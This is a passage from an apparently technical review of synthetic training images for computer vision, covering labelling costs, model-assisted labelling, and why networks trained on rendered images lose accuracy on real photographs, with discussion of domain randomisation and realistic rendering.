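The saving depends partly on what it costs to label real photographs. *How Much Do Image Annotation Services Cost?*, by Admon W., compares the published prices of more than 30 providers. Its publisher, BasicAI, sells such services, so the figures are best treated as a guide to asking prices. A box in a simple image mostly costs $0.015 to $0.10, a polygon drawn around an object $0.03 to $0.20, and a mask $0.05 to $5.00. General teams charge $3 to $12 an hour, while two providers list American workers at about $25 and $29 an hour.

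The companies' published rates are consistent with this. Roboflow's *Save time with Managed Labeling* lists rates from $0.10 per box and $0.20 per polygon, and Label Your Data typically charges $6 an hour. Researchers use similar figures; *Cost-efficient Active Learning for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2026), for example, assumes an hourly wage of $8.

At $6 an hour, a mask that takes 90 minutes costs $9, and masks for all 2,975 Cityscapes training images cost about $26,800. The 196 hours saved on CamVid are worth less than $1,200, which wouldn't pay for much programming. At $25 an hour for American workers, the same hours are worth $4,900.

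Boxes cost so little to draw that labelling alone rarely justifies building a renderer. Labelling the 160 training photographs in the pallet study by Bay and colleagues would cost $160 at $0.10 per box, even if each showed ten pallets. A small order may cost more, because real labelling has fixed costs too. CVAT, which makes labelling software and sells labelling as a service, requires a minimum project value of $5,000 to cover management, training and quality control. F in the formula should therefore be the difference between the fixed costs of the two options. When synthetic images do save money on boxes, it is often because the photographs are hard to obtain.

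Some older figures also depend on services that no longer exist. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), the marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026, so anyone repeating the URSA procedure would need to find workers elsewhere.

### Model-assisted labelling

The savings above are relative to hand-drawn masks. Today a model can propose labels for real photographs, and people only need to check and correct them. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model from Meta that takes a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and returns a mask for every matching object in an image. *LLMSeg* (2026) gives a market price of $0.0043 per image for running the model, compared with $0.67 for rendering an image in Hypersim.

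People's time is the larger cost. To produce training data, Carion and colleagues had SAM 3 propose masks and then checked whether each mask was good and whether any object was missing. If an image failed the second check, a person corrected it. They timed four versions of this work on food and drink, a subject on which they had trained neither SAM 3 nor the checking models. The times are seconds of human work per pair of image and phrase:

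| Method | Object present | Object absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw all masks | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| People start from SAM 3's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People check in separate steps, then correct | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI models check, people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Proposed masks alone saved almost no time. The fourfold gain came mainly from automatically checking phrases that matched nothing in the image, which made up 88.5% of the pairs. A team that already knows which objects its photographs show would cut labelling time by about 36%, the reduction for objects that are present. AWS's *Auto-segmenting objects when performing semantic segmentation labeling with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* advertises savings of "up to 70%" from automatic labelling. That is a seller's best case, and the SAM 3 times show that such a figure can depend heavily on the mix of images.

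At $6 an hour, masks for an object that is present cost 39 cents by hand and 25 cents with the full procedure. If 100 synthetic images were again needed to replace one photograph, each would have to cost less than a quarter of a cent to save money over the full procedure. The quickly rendered BOP images could cost this little, but the fixed cost would take longer to recover. If m were a twentieth of a cent, the team would save 20 cents per photograph and need 50,000 photographs to recover an invented fixed cost of $10,000.

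In *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026), annotators scribble on each object, and an earlier version of SAM turns the scribbles into masks. On Cityscapes, this gave an accuracy similar to that of full masks with 109 hours of labelling instead of 4,463, though the paper also puts the share at 6%, which would be 268 hours. The URSA workers spent 426 hours on the game alone, and the network still needed about 744 photographs with full masks, or another 1,116 hours, to get within 2.7 points of its real-only baseline. On these figures, scribbles would now be cheaper than synthetic images for ordinary street scenes.

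Boxes can also replace masks in training. *Latent Commonality Expectation-Maximisation for Box-supervised Tree Crown Instance Segmentation* (2026) puts the labelling time at 54 seconds for a polygon and 7 for a box. Its method learns the outlines of trees in aerial images mainly from boxes. It used an estimated 300 hours of labelling and was more accurate than a standard network that used 4,311 hours.

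Model assistance works less well on unusual images. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 performs poorly on fine distinctions outside its training data, such as aircraft types and medical terms, and especially on unusual image types, such as thermal images. A small number of human labels can help it adapt. *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026) adapted the original SAM to find avalanches in satellite radar images. An expert needed 1 to 3 minutes to label each image by hand and about 5 to 30 seconds with the model. In a paired test on 25 images, the median speed-up was 60%.

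Model assistance can even slow annotators down. In a video test by Carion and colleagues, annotators given proposed masks took 40% longer than when drawing from scratch, although they found 9% more objects. Admon W. warns that poor proposals can give annotators more to correct and lead them to accept the model's mistakes.

The same approach speeds up drawing 3D boxes. Hurl and colleagues cite an average of 114 seconds to draw one by hand in an indoor dataset. At that rate, labelling the 34,856 cars, pedestrians and cyclists in KITTI's 3D training set would take about 1,100 hours. They also cite a method that uses pretrained models to cut the time for driving scenes by almost 95%, with a slight loss of quality. That would reduce the total to about 55 hours.

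SAM 3 doesn't produce depth maps or optical flow, however. Obtaining these labels without a renderer usually requires special measuring equipment, so the price of a hand-drawn mask is a poor guide to how much rendering saves.

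## How much accuracy is lost on real images, and why?

Synthetic images save money only if a network trained on them is accurate enough to use. Losses as large as the one on CamVid are common. There, a network trained only on game frames scored more than 20 points lower than one trained on photographs. Published figures are hard to compare because studies measure the gap in two ways.

### Shortfall and drop

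The shortfall is the score of a network trained only on real images minus the score of one trained only on synthetic images, with both tested on the same real images. The drop is a single network's score on held-out synthetic images minus its score on real ones.

A study can report the drop without the shortfall. In *Synthetic-to-Real Object Detection using YOLOv11 and Domain Randomization Strategies*, Torquato Niño and Gardi (2025) trained detectors to find a soup can for a competition that allowed only synthetic images of the can for training. Their best detector scored 99.5 mAP@50 on synthetic validation images and 91.0 on the competition's real test images, a drop of 8.5 points. The shortfall is unknown because they had no detector trained on photographs for comparison. It would be 1 point if such a detector scored 92 on the test images, and 8 points if it scored 99. The drop also depends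 on the metric. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, it was larger under mAP@50:95 than under mAP@50.

Both quantities differ from the usual difference between training and test error. Almost every network does somewhat better on its training images than on new images from the same source, because it has partly memorised them. More images from that source usually reduce this difference, but they may not reduce the drop. The soup-can detector scored 99.5 on synthetic images it hadn't trained on, so it had almost no overfitting. It still lost 8.5 points on real images, and more synthetic images of the same kind would probably not have recovered them.

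### A test on fruit

*Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* measures the loss of accuracy on two real test sets. The detectors had to find seven classes of fruit, with red and green apples counted separately, among other, unlabelled objects. The synthetic training sets had 1,000 or 5,000 images, made in Isaac Sim with random lighting, fruit positions and overlaps, and slight changes of camera position. The real training sets had 50 or 100 labelled photographs of plastic fruit. Every detector was a YOLOv8s, a small, fast model, pretrained on COCO.

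The study also trained hybrid detectors on both kinds of image, probably on the synthetic images first and then for 50 more passes on the photographs. This is the more detailed of the paper's two descriptions. The other describes a single training process that combined both kinds of image.

The table gives mAP@50 on the two test sets of 100 photographs each, with mAP@50:95 in brackets:

| Training images | Plastic fruit, same background | Real fruit, new background |
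|---|---|---|
| 50 photographs | 97.8 (87.5) | 74.8 (60.9) |
| 100 photographs | 98.3 (88.3) | 70.3 (56.2) |
| 1,000 synthetic | 62.6 (49.3) | 56.5 (42.2) |
| 5,000 synthetic | 65.6 (50.4) | 51.0 (35.9) |
| 1,000 synthetic + 50 photographs | 97.4 (84.4) | 74.7 (57.6) |
| 5,000 synthetic + 50 photographs | 97.5 (84.6) | 73.7 (56.9) |
| 1,000 synthetic + 100 photographs | 98.3 (87.7) | 74.3 (58.0) |
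| 5,000 synthetic + 100 photographs | 98.4 (87.5) | 68.0 (52.7) |

The shortfall on plastic fruit was 32 to 36 points at mAP@50. Using five times as many synthetic images reduced it by only 3 points. The detector trained on 1,000 synthetic images missed 29% of the fruit, and just over half of the boxes it drew were wrong.

On real fruit, the shortfall was only 14 to 24 points. Both kinds of detector scored lower than on plastic fruit, but the shortfall shrank because those trained on photographs fell more, by 23 and 28 points. The training photographs showed plastic fruit on one background, which was poor preparation for real fruit on another.

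The study's results don't support its conclusion that hybrid training can substantially reduce the need for labelled photographs. With 50 photographs, adding synthetic images barely changed mAP@50 and lowered mAP@50:95 by about 3 to 4 points on both test sets. With 100 photographs, adding 1,000 synthetic images raised the score on real fruit from 70.3 to 74.3, but adding 5,000 lowered it to 68.0. On real fruit, hybrid detectors trained with 50 photographs beat the detector trained on 100 photographs alone, but so did the detector trained on 50 photographs alone. Demonstrating a saving would have required a task for which 50 photographs were clearly too few.

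### What distorts the measurement

Testing only a weak network can understate the accuracy lost by training on synthetic images. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Synthetic-to-Real Domain Gap in 3D Hand Pose Estimation*, trained five networks to locate the joints of a hand in 3D, once on FreiHAND, a collection of real hand images, and once on rendered counterparts of those images. They measured error as the mean distance between predicted and true joints, after shifting, rotating and scaling the prediction to fit the true joints as closely as possible. The least accurate network, S²HAND, had an error of 0.99 cm when trained on real images and 1.02 cm when trained on synthetic ones. The most accurate, simpleHand, had errors of 0.65 and 0.77 cm, a gap four times as large. The researchers suspect that stronger networks overfit more easily to synthetic images.

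A study can also leave out the best real alternative to synthetic images. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned web images, to recognise types of aircraft. Training on 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%. The image generator had itself learned from a public collection of real images, and accuracy reached 82.7% when the team trained on the same number of real aircraft images found by searching that collection.

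Small test sets add random error. If a detector finds a share p of n independent objects, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.75 and n = 100, this is 4.3 points, so the 95% margin is about 8.5 points either way. The margin is 19 points with 20 objects and 1.9 with 2,000. These figures are only a rough guide to the fruit results, because average precision isn't a simple share and a photograph often shows several objects. They suggest that the fall from 74.8 to 70.3 when the number of photographs doubled could be chance, especially as the study gives just one result per setting, but that a shortfall of 32 points could not be.

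The labels of the test images matter too. Torquato Niño and Gardi labelled the real test images themselves before the competition's organisers scored their four best detectors:

| Synthetic training set | Synthetic validation | Real test, own labels | Real test, organisers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.5 | 87.7 | 90.5 |
| Without distant views | 99.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| With extra scenes | 99.5 | 95.2 | 91.0 |
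| With extra scenes, without distant views | 99.5 | 93.0 | 90.0 |

The difference between the best and worst detectors shrank from 7.5 points to 2.5, and the last-place detector moved up to second. The organisers may also have calculated mAP@50 differently, since they did not publish their method.

The table also shows that it is hard to choose a network using synthetic images, since all four detectors scored equally well on them. The two researchers instead looked at the detectors' output on the real test images and adjusted the training settings to improve it. This was sensible given the competition's rules, but it let the test images influence the detectors, so the final score of 91.0 may be slightly too high. A small, separate set of labelled real images for validation would avoid both problems.

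In the fruit study, each detector's validation images came from its own training data, so the synthetic-only detectors were presumably the versions that did best on synthetic images. Other versions might have done better on photographs, which may explain some of the 32-point shortfall.

A network loses some accuracy whenever it is trained on one dataset and tested on another, even if both are real. In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) trained the same car detector on 2,975 images from each of four sources and tested it on 1,480 photographs from KITTI. Virtual KITTI is a rendered dataset that imitates KITTI's street layouts.

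| Training images | Average precision for cars | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (real) | 79.1 | None |
| Cityscapes (real) | 62.7 | 16.4 |
| Virtual KITTI (rendered) | 54.6 | 24.5 |
| Grand Theft Auto V (rendered) | 46.8 | 32.3 |

Training on Cityscapes photographs, taken in the same part of the world and in similar weather, lost half as much accuracy as training on the game frames and two-thirds as much as training on Virtual KITTI. Rendering therefore can't account for the whole loss with either rendered set. Subtracting the Cityscapes loss of 16.4 wouldn't accurately isolate the effect of rendering, because Virtual KITTI, unlike Cityscapes, copies KITTI's layouts.

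Training on synthetic images can even give better accuracy than training on real images, if the real ones come from a different dataset from the test images. On FreiHAND's test images, S²HAND had an error of 1.02 cm after training on the synthetic images and 1.63 cm after training on Dex-YCB, another set of real images. However, Zhao and colleagues had taken the hand poses for the synthetic images from FreiHAND's labels, and pasted in forearms and objects cut from its photographs. Synthetic images can work this well when they closely match the conditions of use, but making these ones required real images that had already been collected and labelled.

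### Texture and light

The causes of the loss are easier to separate with synthetic images than with real ones, because a program can change one thing at a time. *CARLA2Real* (2024) uses Nvidia's division of the gap between simulated and real images into an appearance gap, which is the difference in pixels, and a content gap, which is the difference in which objects occur, where and how often. The appearance gap includes both the look of the scene and the effects of the camera, and the two need different corrections.

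Zhao and colleagues left out one element of their synthetic images at a time and retrained S²HAND. The errors on real test images are in centimetres:

| Synthetic training images | FreiHAND | Dex-YCB |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Without random changes to the frequency spectrum | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| Without forearms | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| Without objects in the hand | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| Forearms and objects as patches of plain colour | 1.04 | 0.92 |

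An image's frequency spectrum describes it as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine detail. Each pattern has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Amplitudes mostly reflect the image's look, such as its texture and contrast, while phases mostly reflect its outlines. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in the review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, note that fine detail varies less among synthetic images than among real ones, probably because synthetic images have fewer textures. The synthetic hand images varied less than real ones at every frequency. Randomly changing their amplitudes while keeping the phases lowered the error by 0.09 cm on FreiHAND, the largest effect in the table, but by only 0.02 cm on Dex-YCB.

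Zhao and colleagues also tried using fewer skin textures and backgrounds. Each background was a panorama that also lit the hand, so this experiment varied scenery and lighting together. Half of the textures and backgrounds, including about 300 panoramas, worked as well as the full set, but the error rose with fewer.

### The camera

A renderer usually computes the light that reaches an ideal camera. A real camera has a lens that blurs the image and bends colours by different amounts, leaving coloured fringes at edges (chromatic aberration). Its sensor adds noise and records only a limited range of brightness, and its software then shifts the colours.

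Carlson and colleagues simulated these effects in the same order and applied them to finished renders. For exposure, they used the formula

I = 255 / (1 + e^(−AS))

where I is the brightness of a pixel, S is the incoming light and A sets the contrast. The program works out S from the rendered pixel, adds a constant to it and converts the result back. Take A = 1 and two neighbouring pixels with brightness 200 and 240. Adding 1 to S changes them to about 232 and 249, so the difference between them shrinks from 40 to less than 18. A pale car against a bright sky can lose its outline in this way.

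They then retrained the car detector on the 2,975 rendered images plus one altered copy of each. On the KITTI photographs, average precision rose by these amounts:

| Simulated effect | Virtual KITTI | Grand Theft Auto V |
|---|---|---|
| Chromatic aberration | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Blur | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Noise | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Colour shift | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Exposure | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| All five | 7.3 | 4.4 |

The separate gains for Virtual KITTI add up to more than 22 points, but all five effects together gave 7.3, so the table doesn't show each effect's share of the shortfall. The larger number of images doesn't explain the gain, since training on all 21,000 or so unaltered Virtual KITTI images raised precision by only 3.7 points. But more varied training images can help any detector, and the same five effects also added 2.8 points when the team applied them to KITTI's own photographs, where there was no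 gap to close. So perhaps 4 or 5 of the 7.3 points came from correcting something specific to the rendered images.

The detectors trained with camera effects seemed to be better mainly at finding small, distant cars, whose few pixels are easily changed by blur or noise. The more recent *VSCD* (2026) found a similar pattern in a network that compares two videos of a place and marks the objects that have changed. The network's ability to detect large changes transferred from synthetic to real videos much better than its ability to detect small and medium ones, and it had particular trouble with exact boundaries. The paper lists motion blur and exposure changes among the difficulties of real video but didn't test their effects separately.

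### Content

Synthetic images can look realistic and still differ from real ones in what they show. Many synthetic hand datasets, for example, show hands with no arm attached. When Zhao and colleagues removed the forearms from their synthetic images, the network sometimes mistook part of a real forearm for the wrist and so misplaced the rest of the hand. Leaving out held objects did the most harm on Dex-YCB, where many of the photographs show people handling things.

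The additions helped even when they didn't look realistic. On FreiHAND, replacing the real cut-outs of forearms and objects with patches of plain colour raised the error by only 0.02 cm, while leaving out either the forearms or the objects raised it by 0.05 cm. The patches worked less well on Dex-YCB.

The range of poses also mattered, even though the team rendered each pose with many textures and backgrounds. The network reached about 80% of its final performance with 5% of FreiHAND's poses, and 97% with 40% of them.

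Content also includes how often an object occurs. The original images for the soup-can competition all contained a can, so a detector had little chance to learn what a scene without one looks like. The extra scenes in the table of soup-can detectors are 738 synthetic images with other objects and no can. Adding them raised the score from 87.7 to 95.2 under the researchers' own labels but only from 90.5 to 91.0 in the official scoring, so the true benefit is uncertain.

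Similarity in content to the real images may matter more than photorealism. Training on Virtual KITTI gave a score almost 8 points higher on KITTI than training on the more photorealistic images from Grand Theft Auto V. Carlson and colleagues attribute this to Virtual KITTI's street layouts, which are similar to KITTI's. But the two rendered datasets differ in many other ways, including the criteria for labelling a car.

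(Label conventions can cause a further loss; the error of S²HAND rose from 1.02 to 1.28 cm when Zhao and colleagues didn't convert the joint positions to FreiHAND's definitions.)

### Shortcuts

A network learns to use anything that helps it predict the label, including flaws that only synthetic images have. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert, 2017) trained a detector on images made by cutting eleven grocery products out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of rooms. Pasting leaves a faint edge around each product but nowhere in the background, so the detector can easily find products in the training images by looking for these edges. In a real kitchen there are no such edges, and the detector has learned too little about what the products look like.

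The team tested this by changing how the program blended the products into the background. These are the results on real kitchen photographs:

| Blending of the edges | mAP@50 |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which also adjusts the lighting | 58.4 |
| A mixture of methods | 72.4 |
| A mixture, with each scene repeated under different methods | 73.7 |

Poisson blending smooths the edges, but using it alone gave worse results than no blending. Mixing blending methods worked better than using any single one, probably because the products no longer all had the same kind of edge. Repeating a scene with different blending further trains the network to ignore the edges, since they change while the products and their labels stay the same.

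A network may also learn to recognise an object by its background, instead of by the object itself, if the object almost always appears in front of the same kind of scenery. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) describes this problem as a spurious correlation.

Shortcuts might explain why adding even a few real images to the training set often helps so much, because a flaw that predicts the label in the synthetic images doesn't predict it in the real ones. Hofmeijer and colleagues consider this possible but treat the question as open. Errors in modelling the camera or the scene, or a different mix of objects, could explain the improvement equally well.

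### A bound on the error

Learning theory offers a formula for how bad the loss can be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier with two possible answers that learns from a source, such as synthetic images, and then works on a target, such as real ones. Their bound is

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the trained classifier, and εₜ(h) and εₛ(h) are its error rates on target and source images. The other two terms depend on H, the set of all classifiers that the training method could have produced.

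The divergence d measures how differently these classifiers can behave on the two kinds of image:

d = 2 × max over h₁, h₂ in H of |Pₛ(h₁ ≠ h₂) − Pₜ(h₁ ≠ h₂)|

Pₛ(h₁ ≠ h₂) is the share of source images on which classifiers h₁ and h₂ give different answers, and Pₜ(h₁ ≠ h₂) is the same share for target images. The formula uses the pair of classifiers for which these shares differ most. Checking whether two classifiers disagree requires no labels, so in principle unlabelled real images are enough to estimate d.

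The last term is the combined error of the best joint classifier, the one member of H that does best on both kinds of image together:

λ = min over h in H of (εₛ(h) + εₜ(h))

If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both synthetic and real images, so a low error on synthetic images gives little reason to expect a low error on real ones.

The proof of the bound uses the best joint classifier, h*. On a real image, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. h* is wrong on real images at a rate of εₜ(h*). By the definition of d, the two disagree on real images at a rate at most ½d higher than on synthetic images. On synthetic images, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most εₛ(h) + εₛ(h*). Since εₛ(h*) + εₜ(h*) = λ, adding these rates gives the bound, εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d + λ.

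Suppose that a program has to decide from brightness alone whether a road is wet. Each classifier in H has a cut-off and calls every road darker than that wet. The renderer's roads are dark only when wet, but many real roads are dark because the asphalt is new:

| Brightness | Share of rendered roads | Share of real roads | Rendered label | Real label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark | 40% | 30% | Wet | Wet |
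| Dark | 10% | 30% | Wet | Dry |
| Medium | 10% | 10% | Dry | Dry |
| Bright | 40% | 30% | Dry | Dry |

A classifier trained on the rendered roads puts its cut-off between dark and medium, and makes no errors on them, so εₛ(h) = 0. Two classifiers disagree about the roads between their cut-offs. The largest difference in shares is for the dark roads, at 10% and 30%, so d is 2 × 0.2 and ½d is 0.2. The best joint classifier has its cut-off between very dark and dark. It is wrong about 10% of the rendered roads and none of the real ones, so λ = 0.1. The bound is

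0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3

The trained classifier labels all the dark real roads as wet, so it misclassifies exactly 30% of real roads. The bound is as tight as possible in this case.

Now suppose that the dark real roads are wet after all. The images are the same, so εₛ(h) and d don't change. But the classifier is now right about every road, so λ is 0 and the bound is 20%. Without labels for the real images, a team can't tell whether its classifier is wrong about 30% of real roads or none of them. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Estimating λ requires labelled target data, and anyone with enough of it wouldn't need to rely on a classifier trained on the source. In their experiments they assumed λ was negligible.

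A large divergence d also doesn't mean that the trained classifier will do badly on real images, and it doesn't show whether light, the camera or the content is responsible. People estimate d by training another classifier to tell synthetic images from real ones. If this second classifier mislabels 5% of each kind, then ½d is at least 1 − (0.05 + 0.05), or 0.9. The bound then allows an error rate of 90% or more, although guessing at random would give 50%. Yet a neural network can often tell renders from photographs by details such as noise, even if those details hardly affect the task.

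Estimating d from a limited number of images adds another term to the bound:

4 × √((2v × log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each source, v measures the complexity of H and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews from Amazon, using simple classifiers with v = 1,601. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 9.7, though an error rate can't exceed 1. They left it out of their calculations and say that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

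Other bounds of this type have the same weakness. Breitholtz (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image classification and found all of them vacuous, meaning they ruled out nothing of interest. Replacing d with a more familiar distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, doesn't solve the problem either. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance by which one would have to shift synthetic images to turn them into real ones. Odunlami and colleagues prove that the kind of classifier they searched for, accurate only on synthetic images, can exist however small this distance is.

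The divergence can still help compare datasets. In the Amazon experiment, classifiers made more errors on clothing reviews when they were trained on products whose reviews were easier to tell from clothing reviews. A team could similarly rank candidate synthetic datasets by how easily their images can be told from unlabelled real photographs, though a result for text may not carry over to images.

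Labelling some real images is a far more effective way to find out how accurate a classifier is. If a team labels 1,000 randomly chosen real images that were not used in training or validation, the true error rate will be within 4.3 percentage points of the measured rate with 95% probability. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. The calculation does not require d or λ, and it holds whether the training images were real or synthetic.

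## Should synthetic images be more realistic or more varied?

A team can try to reduce the loss of accuracy on real images by making its renders look more like photographs. It can also vary them so widely that real photographs fall within the range of the training images. Time and money spent on one approach are not available for the other. At the rendering times that Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues reported, one high-quality image takes as long to render as 48 low-quality ones, each of which could show a different arrangement of objects and lights.

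### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation is the strategy of wide variation. As an algorithm, it has five steps:

1. List the properties of the scene that can vary, such as lights, textures, background and camera position, and set a range for each.
2. For each image, draw a random value for every property, usually with equal probability across the range.
3. Draw again if the scene is unusable, for example because two objects overlap.
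4. Render the image and compute its label from the same values.
5. Train the network on the resulting images.

Training then looks for the weights w that minimise

average over ξ of L(f(R(ξ); w), y(ξ))

where ξ is one set of random values, R(ξ) is the rendered image, y(ξ) is its label, f is the network and L is the loss. If a car's colour changes from image to image and its label doesn't, a network that relies on colour makes errors and its average loss rises. Training therefore favours cues that work in all the images, such as shape, and these are more likely to work in photographs too.

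In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to locate an object on a table for a robot. The objects were eight simple shapes, such as a cone and a cube. The simulator covered every surface, including the robot, with a random, unrealistic texture, which was a plain colour, a colour gradient or a checker pattern. It also varied the lights, put up to ten other objects on the table and moved the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm.

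On 480 webcam images, the networks located the objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The team then left out one kind of variation at a time. These are the average errors on real images, in centimetres:

| Training images | Object alone | Other objects present | Object partly hidden |
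|---|---|---|---|
| All variations | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Without image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Without camera movement | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Without other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

A network trained only on images with one object on the table often failed when there was a second. Accuracy also fell markedly when the training images used fewer than 1,000 random sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, training on 10,000 images worked about as well as training on 1,000, so new object positions added little without new textures.

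Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, extended the method to finding cars in KITTI's street photographs. They covered 36 car models with random pictures from Flickr, lit them with 1 to 12 lights and set them against random photographs. They also added "flying distractors", unrelated objects such as cones and trees that hang in the air and sometimes hide part of a car. The images look like collages, but a game engine could produce 30 a second.

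A detector trained on 50,000 of these images with all the variations reached an average precision of 73.7 on 500 KITTI photographs. Keeping the lights fixed lowered the score by 6.1 points, leaving out the random textures on the cars by 4.7, and leaving out the distractors by 1.1. In a separate test with a pretrained backbone, accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 images.

A recent use is a robot that plays Chef's Hat, a card game with 18 card designs. Gäde, Kerzel and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Table*, simulated games and rendered each position twice, once in a fixed standard scene and once with random changes. The changes included:

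- lights moved by up to 2 m along two axes, with random colours
- walls and floor covered in random rectangles and ellipses
- the camera moved by up to 10 cm along each axis and turned by up to 0.2 radians (about 11°)
- a field of view between 90° and 135°, because the distortion of the robot's fisheye lenses was hard to model

On 100 real images, the same network scored 84.5 mAP@50 when trained on the randomised images and 51.4 when trained on the standard ones. When the team combined it with a second network that finds the zones of the playing field, the average number of cards missing from their zones fell from 7.0 to 1.6 per image. The standard scenes came from the same simulator and were no more realistic, so the experiment shows the value of variety but doesn't compare it with realism.

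The printed faces of the cards stayed the same, since the network has to tell the cards apart by their designs. Random textures suit cars because a car can be any colour, but on a road sign they would erase the information the network needs. Tremblay and colleagues left objects like road signs to future work.

### Ranges and layouts

Ranges that are too wide waste training images. Suppose that camera height, camera tilt and brightness each vary over a range ten times as wide as in the real photographs. If the program draws them independently, only one image in 1,000 is realistic in all three respects. Training can still work, since Tobin and colleagues showed that a network can learn from images that are all unrealistic. However, the network has to learn to handle many situations that will never occur in use.

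One remedy is guided randomisation, which uses knowledge of the task or results on real images to limit the ranges. Zhu, Henningsson and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization for Object Detection in Manufacturing Applications using Synthetic Data*, limited the tilt of five truck-cabin parts to 30° because workers only ever see one side of them at the workstation. However, a detector trained this way may fail if someone later puts a part down on its other side.

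Another remedy is structured randomisation, which keeps the layout plausible and randomises the details. A program might first choose a road's shape and number of lanes, then put cars in the lanes and pedestrians on the pavement, with random models, colours and lighting. The network can then learn that cars appear on roads. Tremblay and colleagues suspected that their images lacked this information. Their detectors made fewer false detections than those trained on Virtual KITTI at most levels of recall, but more when they had to find nearly every car. The hardest cars to find may be those in rows of parked cars, which random placement almost never produces.

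Evidence from pasted images is mixed. *Generating Images with Physics-Based Rendering for an Industrial Object Detection Task* (Eversberg and Lambrecht, 2021) describes two comparisons. In one, pasting objects where they would normally occur, such as aeroplanes in the sky, gave considerably better accuracy than pasting them anywhere. In the other, which used household products, random positions worked better than placing the products on tables and other surfaces. One possible reason is that aeroplanes differ a lot from each other, so the surroundings help to identify them, whereas a particular cereal box has the same print wherever it appears.

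Layout also matters for parts of complex assemblies, where Rawal, Sompura and Hintze (2023) warn that domain randomisation may not work. An installed part can be hard to distinguish from similar parts around it, and a detector trained on loose parts then produces false matches.

### Realistic light and materials

Nikolenko noted in 2019 that early work on domain randomisation assumed realism was unnecessary. Later experiments tested that assumption with physically based rendering, which simulates how light interacts with each material.

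Zhu and colleagues compared materials and rendering methods separately. They trained detectors on rendered images of four groups of industrial parts, using either realistic materials only or a mixture that also included random colours and photographs. They then rendered each version by rasterisation and by ray tracing. The table gives mAP@50 on real images, averaged over three runs:

| Parts | Mixed textures, rasterised | Mixed textures, ray-traced | Realistic materials, rasterised | Realistic materials, ray-traced |
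|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts for a robot to handle | 90.2 | 91.9 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Truck cabin | 92.0 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Truck roof | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Truck transmission | 94.2 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 95.3 |

For the robot's parts, which the team rendered as metal, realistic materials raised the score by 4.5 points with ray tracing but lowered it slightly with rasterisation. Much of what a camera sees on bare metal is a reflection of the surroundings, and rasterisation only approximates reflections. Realistic materials may therefore help little without realistic lighting. For the cabin parts, many of which are plain black, ray tracing added about 2 points and realistic materials added nothing. The roof parts were easy to detect with every method.

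Even the most realistic of these training sets had random backgrounds, lights and camera positions. The experiment therefore shows what realistic objects add to varied scenes, but not that realism can replace variety.

*The Power of Light* (2026) examines indirect light, which reaches an object after bouncing off floors, walls and machines. The experiment used ray-traced images of eight industrial components, either above a bare floor or inside a complete model of a factory. There were three levels of brightness and two cameras, one looking down from near the lamps and one looking from the side. (A third scene had no floor, which brings the total to 18 training sets.) The mAP scores on real images were:

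| Camera | Brightness | Bare floor | Whole factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Low | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| Above | Medium | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Above | High | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Side | Low | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Side | Medium | 63.8 | 72.5 |
| Side | High | 60.2 | 75.8 |

From above, both scenes show the same white floor, so the factory scene differs only in its lighting. It raised the score by at most 0.7 points. In bright light it lowered the score by 5.3 points, probably because reflections from the lamps washed out the surface detail.

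In the side view, the factory also replaces an empty black background, and the score rose by up to 15.6 points. The experiment can't separate the effects of light and background here. *The Power of Light* attributes the gain to an interaction between the two. But the results for the view from above suggest that the light contributed little by itself, so the more varied background may have been the main cause.

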